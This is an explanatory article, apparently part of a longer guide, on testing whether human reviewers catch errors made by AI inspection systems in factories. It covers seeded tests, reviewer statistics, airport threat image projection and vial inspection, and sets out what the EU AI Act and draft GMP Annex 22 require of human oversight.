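When the queue reaches its limit, the factory can call a second reviewer, slow the line or let the remaining rejects stand. It shouldn't release parts automatically, because that would turn correct rejects into escapes. Letting rejects stand is safer, but no person has reviewed those parts, so the records should mark them as unreviewed. A burst of rejects is also a reason to alert the supervisor.

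## Testing whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Reviewers with a good screen and regular breaks may still confirm wrong verdicts, and it is often impossible to tell from a station's ordinary records whether they do. Neither a signature nor a high agreement rate proves that anyone looked at the item. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This audit is worth doing, but when 99% of rejects are correct, a sample of 200 agreements contains only about two wrong verdicts, which is too few to judge a reviewer. A seeded test adds enough wrong verdicts to measure how the reviewer handles them.

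### Reading an override rate

The *override rate* is the share of the machine's rejects that the reviewer overturns. A perfect reviewer would overturn 68% of rejects on the invented line, where 32% are correct, but only 1% on a line where 99% are correct. The factory therefore can't interpret the override rate until it has measured how often the machine's rejects are wrong.

Even a rate that matches the machine's error rate doesn't prove good judgement. The table compares four reviewers who each see the invented line's 293 rejects.

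| Reviewer | Override rate | Good parts recovered | Defective parts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 68% | 198 | 0 |
| Original example (*c* = 90%, *r* = 80%) | 57% | 158 | 9.5 |
| Overturns 68% at random | 68% | 134 | 64 |
| Confirms everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With *v* as the positive predictive value, the override rate is

(1 − *v*) × *r* + *v* × (1 − *c*).

Many pairs of *c* and *r* give the same overturn rate. A reviewer with a *c* of 60% and an *r* of 65% also overturns 57% of the rejects, but releases four times as many defective parts as the reviewer in the original example.

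An experienced inspector can measure *v* by examining a random sample of rejects, with plenty of time and good light, before the reviewer sees them. On this line, a sample of 200 gives *v* to within six or seven percentage points. Changes in the two rates can then reveal some problems. If a smeared lens doubles the false rejects, a reviewer with unchanged *c* and *r* will overturn 66% of rejects instead of 57%. A reviewer who still overturns 57% may be answering out of habit.

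### A seeded test for a review station

The following test would suit the invented line:

1. Collect parts whose condition the factory can prove with a microscope, an electrical test or repeated independent inspections. One inspection isn't enough, since Torbeck (2010) puts the effectiveness of even trained inspectors at about 80% to 85%. Leave out parts if experts disagree about whether their flaws count as defects.
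2. Give reject verdicts to 60 good parts and 60 defective ones. The good parts are planted machine errors, and the defective parts show how often the reviewer wrongly overrules the machine. On some of the defective parts, put the mark on a harmless spot.
3. If people also review accepted parts, plant 60 defective parts there with accept verdicts.
4. Spread the planted rejects over several shifts, including busy periods and the last hour. At 15 a shift, the 120 rejects take eight shifts and add about 25 minutes of work to each.
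5. Make the planted parts look like normal work, with plausible scores and current batch codes. A part with worn edges from repeated handling will give itself away.
6. Score the two kinds of reject separately, to get *r* from the good parts and *c* from the defective ones.

A test that counts only how many of the 60 planted machine errors a reviewer catches would give a perfect score to someone who releases every part, including the defective ones.

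The test parts also have to last. *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set*, which concerns injectable medicines, specifies a set that stays stable for years, withstands repeated handling and covers the defects that occur in routine production. A factory should replace some of the parts regularly, because the set gets easier as parts wear and reviewers come to recognize them.

### Comparing reviewers with their unaided judgement

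The same reviewers should also judge the same parts without the machine's verdicts, preferably several weeks earlier or later. Half the reviewers can start with the verdicts and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The unaided round should include ordinary accepted parts, so that reviewers can't assume the machine rejected every part they see.

Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 12 of the 60 planted false rejects. If they also reject nine of those good parts without seeing the machine's verdict, the verdict explains little of the error, and better light or clearer defect standards may help more than a new screen. If they reject only two, the verdict probably causes most of the mistakes.

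The test should compare reviewers' decisions on each part with and without the machine's verdict. If reviewers misjudged ten parts only when they saw the verdict and none only when they didn't, chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tests (2 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.002). A split of five to two could easily be chance.

### How much a score can prove

A reviewer who catches 48 of 60 planted errors scores 80%, but another 60 parts might give a different result. If *x* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

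[*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

| Planted errors | Caught | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 60 | 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| 240 | 192 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

A reviewer who catches all 60 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, because someone with that rate would catch all 60 in about one test in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

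That matters most for *c*, which on the invented line must reach about 93% for review to break even if each escape costs €50, or 99% if each costs €500. To show with 95% confidence that *c* is at least 93%, a reviewer must confirm all of 42 planted defective parts, or all but one of 66. Showing 99% requires confirming all of 299 parts, which takes about 40 shifts at seven or eight parts a shift. A factory with expensive escapes may find it easier to accept the machine's rejects without review than to prove its reviewers are accurate enough.

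Small tests also rank reviewers unreliably. If one reviewer catches 48 of 60 and another catches 42, the gap is ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15. The calculations also assume that the cases are independent, so showing 20 parts three times each gives less information than showing 60 different parts.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports test screeners during normal work on a far larger scale. *Threat image projection* (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb or weapon into the image of a real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the system had inserted one. If it had, they must inspect the bag again without the fake threat.

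Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but a score that has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8. On average, reaching 0.7 took 125 projected threats per screener, reaching 0.8 took 214 and reaching 0.9 took 481.

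The Spearman–Brown formula described well how reliability rose with test length. If a test has reliability *R*, a test *m* times as long has reliability *mR* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*R*). Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82. Reliability also depends on how much the reviewers differ from one another, so a factory can't assume the airport's numbers apply to its own reviewers.

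Over the four years, the number needed for 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Screeners' average scores also rose, leaving less difference between good and weaker screeners. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the stored images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

They also compared the TIP scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher TIP scores did better in these tests, but on average screeners found only 79% of the items, a lower rate than for projected threats. A planted-case score is therefore better for comparing people than for predicting how many real threats, or defects, they will find.

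Unrealistic images may explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and considered 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through another object or a gun lay openly on a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside bags.

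TIP also measures misses better than false alarms. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) found that cabin screeners raised alarms on between 0% and 19% of images without a projected threat. A screener who raises many alarms will catch more threats without being better at recognising them. In hold baggage screening, the system can show complete stored images. Half of the bags planted there were harmless, so the study could measure false alarms directly. A factory can do the same by planting both good and defective parts.

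Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback may lead screeners to assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that it didn't project a threat. An auditor who pulls out a suspicious part and learns that nobody planted it might likewise put it back. The station should keep the part out until someone has examined it.

### The Knapp method for vial inspection

Drug makers test inspectors with known good and defective containers. The *Knapp method*, named after Julius Knapp, treats detection as a probability, since the same person may reject a vial on one occasion and pass it on the next. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how the drug maker LEO Pharma used the method at its Vernouillet plant. Five inspectors each examined a test kit ten times, giving 50 results per container. Containers rejected at least 70% of the time formed the reject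 zone mentioned earlier.

The average rejection rate within that zone is the *reject zone efficiency*. The machine then inspects the same kit repeatedly, and its average rejection rate for those containers must equal or exceed the inspectors'. The number of passes needed depends on the size of the reject zone. With an efficiency of 88%, the method needs 12 passes if the zone contains 80 containers but 31 if it contains 30.

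Too few inspections can put containers in the wrong zone. A container that inspectors reject 60% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of reaching the 70% mark in ten inspections, compared with about 10% in 50. If it reaches the mark, that chance result also inflates the inspectors' measured efficiency.

The method compares people with a machine but doesn't test them together. A factory that wants people to confirm rejects needs a third trial, in which reviewers see the machine's decisions, because people and machine together can do worse than the machine alone. Melchore (2010), in *Prerequisites for Optimized Performance of the Eisai 1088W Automated Inspection System*, rules out manual re-inspection of containers that the machine has given a final reject, because a less capable process would overrule a more capable one.

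An average can also hide an inspector's poor performance. An article from ISPE, a pharmaceutical engineering society, recommends *attribute agreement analysis*, which calculates error rates for each inspector and each container.

*Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025) describes how to qualify individual inspectors. To pass, an inspector must find every critical defect and a set share of the major ones, while rejecting no more than perhaps 5% to 10% of the good containers. Inspectors requalify at least once a year. The defective containers in the test kit carry invisible marks, and staff keep a logbook and check the kit at least every six months.

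Some regulators' inspectors expect these exams to cover fatigue at the end of a shift. Posset and colleagues doubt that they can, because people whose jobs depend on the result are nervous, and adrenaline counteracts tiredness. An exam therefore shows how well an inspector performs when trying hard, and parts planted in normal work are more likely to show how well the inspector performs late in a shift.

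### Simulated flaws with feedback

In materials testing, Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*, developed a cheaper way to produce test cases. They used ultrasound to scan a steel weld containing three cracks, then extracted the crack signals and inserted them at other places in clean scan data. By varying the signal strength, they could imitate cracks of different sizes. Each full test had 150 images, many without a crack.

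Nine trainees used the tool during a week-long course. One group saw its hits, misses and false calls after every image, and the other did not. Virkkunen and colleagues measured the crack size that each trainee could find 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. The feedback group clearly improved, except for one trainee who found more small cracks but still missed some large ones.

The study gives only limited support for feedback. The four trainees in the feedback group completed three or four full tests each, while the others completed one or two, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Virkkunen and colleagues excluded the ninth trainee, who had made 1,290 false calls. The course hadn't penalised false calls, which again shows why a test has to count them.

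A factory could insert defects into images of good logos in the same way if its reviewers work from a screen. Reviewers who handle the parts need physical samples. Feedback makes the tool useful for training, but a factory that wants to measure normal performance should hold back the results until the test ends.

### What planted cases change

People often miss rare defects, so planting more makes reviewers more likely to find them by raising the defect rate they see. In reject review on the invented line, planting seven or eight defective parts a shift, plus as many good ones, raises the defective share only from about 32% to 33%.

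Planted defects change an audit of accepted parts far more. A normal audit of 970 parts per shift contains, on average, one escape every two shifts. Adding ten defects raises the share of defective parts from about 0.05% to 1.1%, roughly a 20-fold increase. If the factory plants them every shift, auditors always work at the higher rate, and any extra alertness is a benefit. If it plants them for only one week a year, the result may be a poor measure of how auditors perform in the other 51 weeks.

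The opposite problem can arise on a line where 99% of rejects are correct. Among 300 rejects, only three are false, so planting seven or eight false rejects more than triples the number. Reviewers may then start to overturn correct rejects. Melchore saw a similar change in vial inspectors, who became more inclined to reject when 25% of the containers in a kit were defective, but not when 16% to 21% were.

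Physical samples could also reach customers. A reviewer with a *c* of 90% would release about six of the 60 planted defective parts, and the factory must stop them all before shipping. Each sample should carry an invisible code that a scanner can read before released parts rejoin the line. Staff should also count the samples at the end of every shift and, if one is missing, hold the shift's output until they find it.

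Planted images avoid this problem, but if one temporarily replaces the picture of a real part, the software must ensure that the part still gets its own review. Otherwise, the reviewer's answer to the test could send a defective part back to the line.

### Conditions to check besides the score

A good score is weak evidence of normal performance if the factory ran the test on a quiet day and reviewers usually have three seconds per part. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists presentation time, access to relevant information and the perceived downsides of intervening among the factors that affect whether a person notices a problem and acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers working under a throughput target must be able to override the machine without harming their careers. A factory should check these conditions during the test and in normal production.

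| Condition | How to check it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time per item | Compare viewing times in quiet and busy periods | Reviewers confirm rejects faster than they could open and search the image |
| Access to the part | Watch how reviewers handle a doubtful reject | They have only the photograph that the model used |
| Authority to overturn | Follow a sample of released parts | The parts are still in the scrap bin, or a manager has to approve each release |
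| No penalty for slowing the line | Read the bonus rules and ask about the last stoppage | Reviewers overturn fewer rejects when production is behind schedule, though the machine's error rate is unchanged |
| Action on overturned verdicts | Trace repeated false rejects to a repair or model update | The same reflection causes false rejects month after month |

Acting on overturned verdicts can save parts and make the reviewer's job easier. If one badly placed lamp causes half of the 198 false rejects on the invented line, moving the lamp removes 99 parts from the review queue, which frees about 2.7 hours per shift at 98 seconds each. It also raises the share of correct rejects from 32% to 49%, which gives the reviewer less reason to dismiss the machine's alarms.

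## What the law asks of human oversight in inspection

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, and the overseer must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Most models that inspect parts in a factory will probably not be high-risk, but the Act covers some models that check safety-critical equipment, and suppliers may cite it as evidence that their review step works. Medicines have separate manufacturing rules, and a draft addition to them comes closer than the Act to addressing how well the reviewer performs.

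### When an inspection model is high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. One is to appear in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses such as education and credit scoring. Judging parts isn't on that list, although an AI system that evaluated the reviewers could be, since the list also includes monitoring workers' performance. The other way runs through product safety law and matters more for inspection. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), two conditions must both hold:

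- The AI system is a safety component of a product that falls under the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product.
- That product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules.

A system can be a safety component because its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or because its failure would endanger them. The Commission gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. It would be a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire, even though its purpose is to save energy.

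In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified the definition of a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table applies these rules to four invented models.

| Model | Part of a regulated product? | Could a mistake injure someone? | Likely status |
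|---|---|---|---|
| Factory camera that looks for scratches on a gas boiler's casing | No | No | Not high-risk |
| Factory camera that looks for cracked seals in the boiler's gas valve | No | Yes | Probably not high-risk, but open to dispute |
| Camera inside a lift that checks the ropes for wear | Yes | Yes | High-risk, so Article 14 applies |
| Camera on a production machine that stops it when a hand is in the way | Yes, the machine | Yes | Can be high-risk, but machinery law sets the duties |

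A missed scratch may cost the factory money, but the draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss from "endangerment". The exemption for cosmetic checks covers only models used "solely" for that purpose, so a model that looks for both scratches and cracks can't rely on it.

The valve camera is harder to classify, and many factories have a similar one. If it misses a faulty valve, gas could leak into someone's kitchen, and the draft guidelines count false negatives as a malfunction. But they also describe a safety component as part of the regulated product, and the camera stays in the factory. On that reading, the model isn't high-risk, however dangerous a missed fault would be. The Omnibus's rule on dangerous failures doesn't repeat this limit, although the definition of a safety component still refers to a component of a product or of an AI system. The European Commission published the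 guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, so a factory that inspects safety-critical parts should take legal advice on whether its model is high-risk.

The lift camera meets both conditions. The draft guidelines list detecting wear in safety-related parts as a possible safety function, and EU law requires an outside body to assess a new lift.

Another change affects the hand-detecting camera. The European Union moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Cobalt concludes that AI in machinery, including automated production lines, largely remains outside the AI Act.

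### Dates and duties

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as the lift. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that has sold one unit before the deadline can also keep selling the same type and model. Someone who buys a lift camera in 2029 may therefore get one that never had to comply with Article 14, so they should ask the supplier whether it does.

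By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product safety laws already give equal or better protection, and in those cases it may further limit the oversight duties in Article 14.

The Act divides duties between a *provider*, who develops a system and supplies it under their own name, and a *deployer*, who uses it. A factory that builds a model for its own line can be both, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a system's first use by its maker (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

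Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system, even a camera that checks for scratches, to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with it. Since the Omnibus, the article has stated that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A factory could meet this duty with a sensible training course without ever finding out whether its reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

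### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not to keep good parts from being scrapped. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

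Suppose the lift camera takes a lift out of service whenever it detects a broken wire in a rope, and a technician looks at the image and decides whether the lift may run again. The technician is then reviewing reject decisions. Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable the technician to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

1. **Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.** An overall accuracy figure would not help the technician much. They need to know which kinds of damage the camera tends to miss and what dirt or grease does to its images. Monitoring also has to include ropes that the model passed.
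2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act describes this as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** The technician has to know how to read a score, and that damage may lie outside a marked area.
4. **Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system.** This requires a working control and enough time to use it.
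5. **Intervene or stop the system in a safe state.** For a lift this could mean travelling to the nearest floor and opening the doors. A production line would also need its quarantine procedure.

The fourth power, to override the system, can do harm as well as good. A technician who overrides a correct alarm about a damaged rope returns the lift to service with that rope. The Siemens workers who saw only a quality score often overrode correct verdicts.

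Nothing in the list requires a person to confirm each verdict. The Act requires that only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a supervisor who can step in may be enough. If a company finds that its reviewers release too many real defects, it could therefore let the model's rejects stand and have people audit what the model accepts, provided that someone can still override and stop the system.

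Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who needs a manager's signature for every release, or whose bonus depends on speed, arguably lacks the necessary authority or support.

### Who has to deal with automation bias?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. They examine who must act on the clause and how anyone could enforce it. Their paper predates the Omnibus, but the Omnibus left the clause unchanged.

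The clause places the duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. However, the bias occurs at the deployer's site, where the deployer controls other causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. The lift camera's maker can't prevent a maintenance company from giving one technician 400 alarms a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. This argument relies on reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, which they call plausible rather than certain, since Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question.

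They also expect some providers to treat the clause as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They argue that "effective" would have no meaning if nobody assessed whether a measure worked. The experiments described earlier support them on the facts, since warnings alone had little effect.

Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong confirmation rarely shows that the machine caused the error. Recreating the work as an experiment after an accident would probably cost too much, and courts have no standard test for automation bias to rely on. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove a breach for now. An expert could read the overseer's instructions and check decision time stamps for signs of inattention.

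Another obstacle is that people may disagree on the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system helps choose job candidates, and its provider sees a sign of unfairness if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If four of ten men and three of ten women get interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios.

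Inspection largely avoids this obstacle because a laboratory can count the broken wires in a rope, and a factory can pressure-test a valve. The company can also keep the results of its seeded tests. The clause is therefore easier to enforce for inspection than for hiring, at least where the company has tested its reviewers before anything goes wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier's most important warning for inspection concerns *overcorrection*, in which people discount correct outputs. Because Article 14 mentions only over-reliance, providers have an incentive to make overseers more sceptical. The paper suggests that lawmakers may have accepted some human error to keep decisions with people. That may be defensible when the alternative is a machine refusing someone a loan, but in reject review overcorrection is a form of disuse that lets defects through. A warning that made the lift technician doubt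 every alarm could serve the clause on automation bias while working against Article 14's purpose of protecting health and safety.

To make the duty more concrete, they propose that *harmonised standards*, the technical documents that help companies comply with the Act, refer to the latest research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for the bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand such expensive testing for every high-risk system. A checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, would be cheaper, but it would miss a reviewer who works under good conditions and still makes poor decisions.

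### The draft rule for medicines

The product laws listed in Annex I don't cover vials and tablets, so a model that inspects them comes under the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. Regulators consulted from July to October 2025 on a new part of those rules, Annex 22 on artificial intelligence.

According to the summary of the draft in ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, when a model informs an operator's decision, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibilities. The company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process, and it should keep records. Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the company has tested the model.

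The comparison with a manual process could matter a lot for vial inspection. If the qualification tests for manual inspectors also applied to a person who rechecks ejected vials, the company would need performance figures for that person too.

ECA makes these points when discussing generative AI in non-critical work, but inspecting injectable medicines is critical. A drug maker should therefore read the draft to check whether the operator provisions cover its inspection model.

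The draft of Annex 22 has also been under revision. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported in April that regulators had finished reviewing the consultation comments. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the European Medicines Agency then scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July to gather further input on topics including human oversight. The agency was reconsidering the draft's position that generative AI should not be used in critical applications. The operator provisions may change too, so companies should check the current version before designing procedures around them.

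### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The evidence suggests that people can't perform the checks these policies require. The policies then give flawed algorithms legitimacy, because an agency can point to the human in charge instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm.

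The invented production line shows how this could happen in a factory. Its reviewer may know the model's limits, have read about automation bias, and have override and stop buttons. Someone checking the station against Article 14's list might find nothing missing. Yet this reviewer lets through more defective parts than the model would alone, and the signature on each release makes the process look safer.

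But Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad for inspection, because the Siemens workers who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the model alone. People can do this job under some conditions but not others, which is a reason to measure their performance.

The main reply to Green is that a rule can require evidence of performance as well as a person's presence. Laux and Ruschemeier's "gold standard" would require this, and the draft Annex 22 moves in the same direction. Green would accept much of this. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves it. He would put the burden of proof on the organisation before it starts using the system, whereas a monitoring rule may reveal poor oversight only after months of use.

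| Text | What it requires | Evidence that the person catches errors? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for staff's AI literacy | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people can oversee effectively | Not expressly, though Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "effectively" implies some assessment |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Not expressly |
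| Draft Annex 22, as ECA summarises it | Monitoring of the operator's training and consistent performance | Yes, in general terms |

Even the medicines draft, as ECA describes it, sets no minimum standard for reviewers' performance. A reviewer who does equally poorly every month could still show "consistent performance". The company would still have to set its own minimum *c* and *r*, and decide in advance what happens to the review step if its reviewers fall short.
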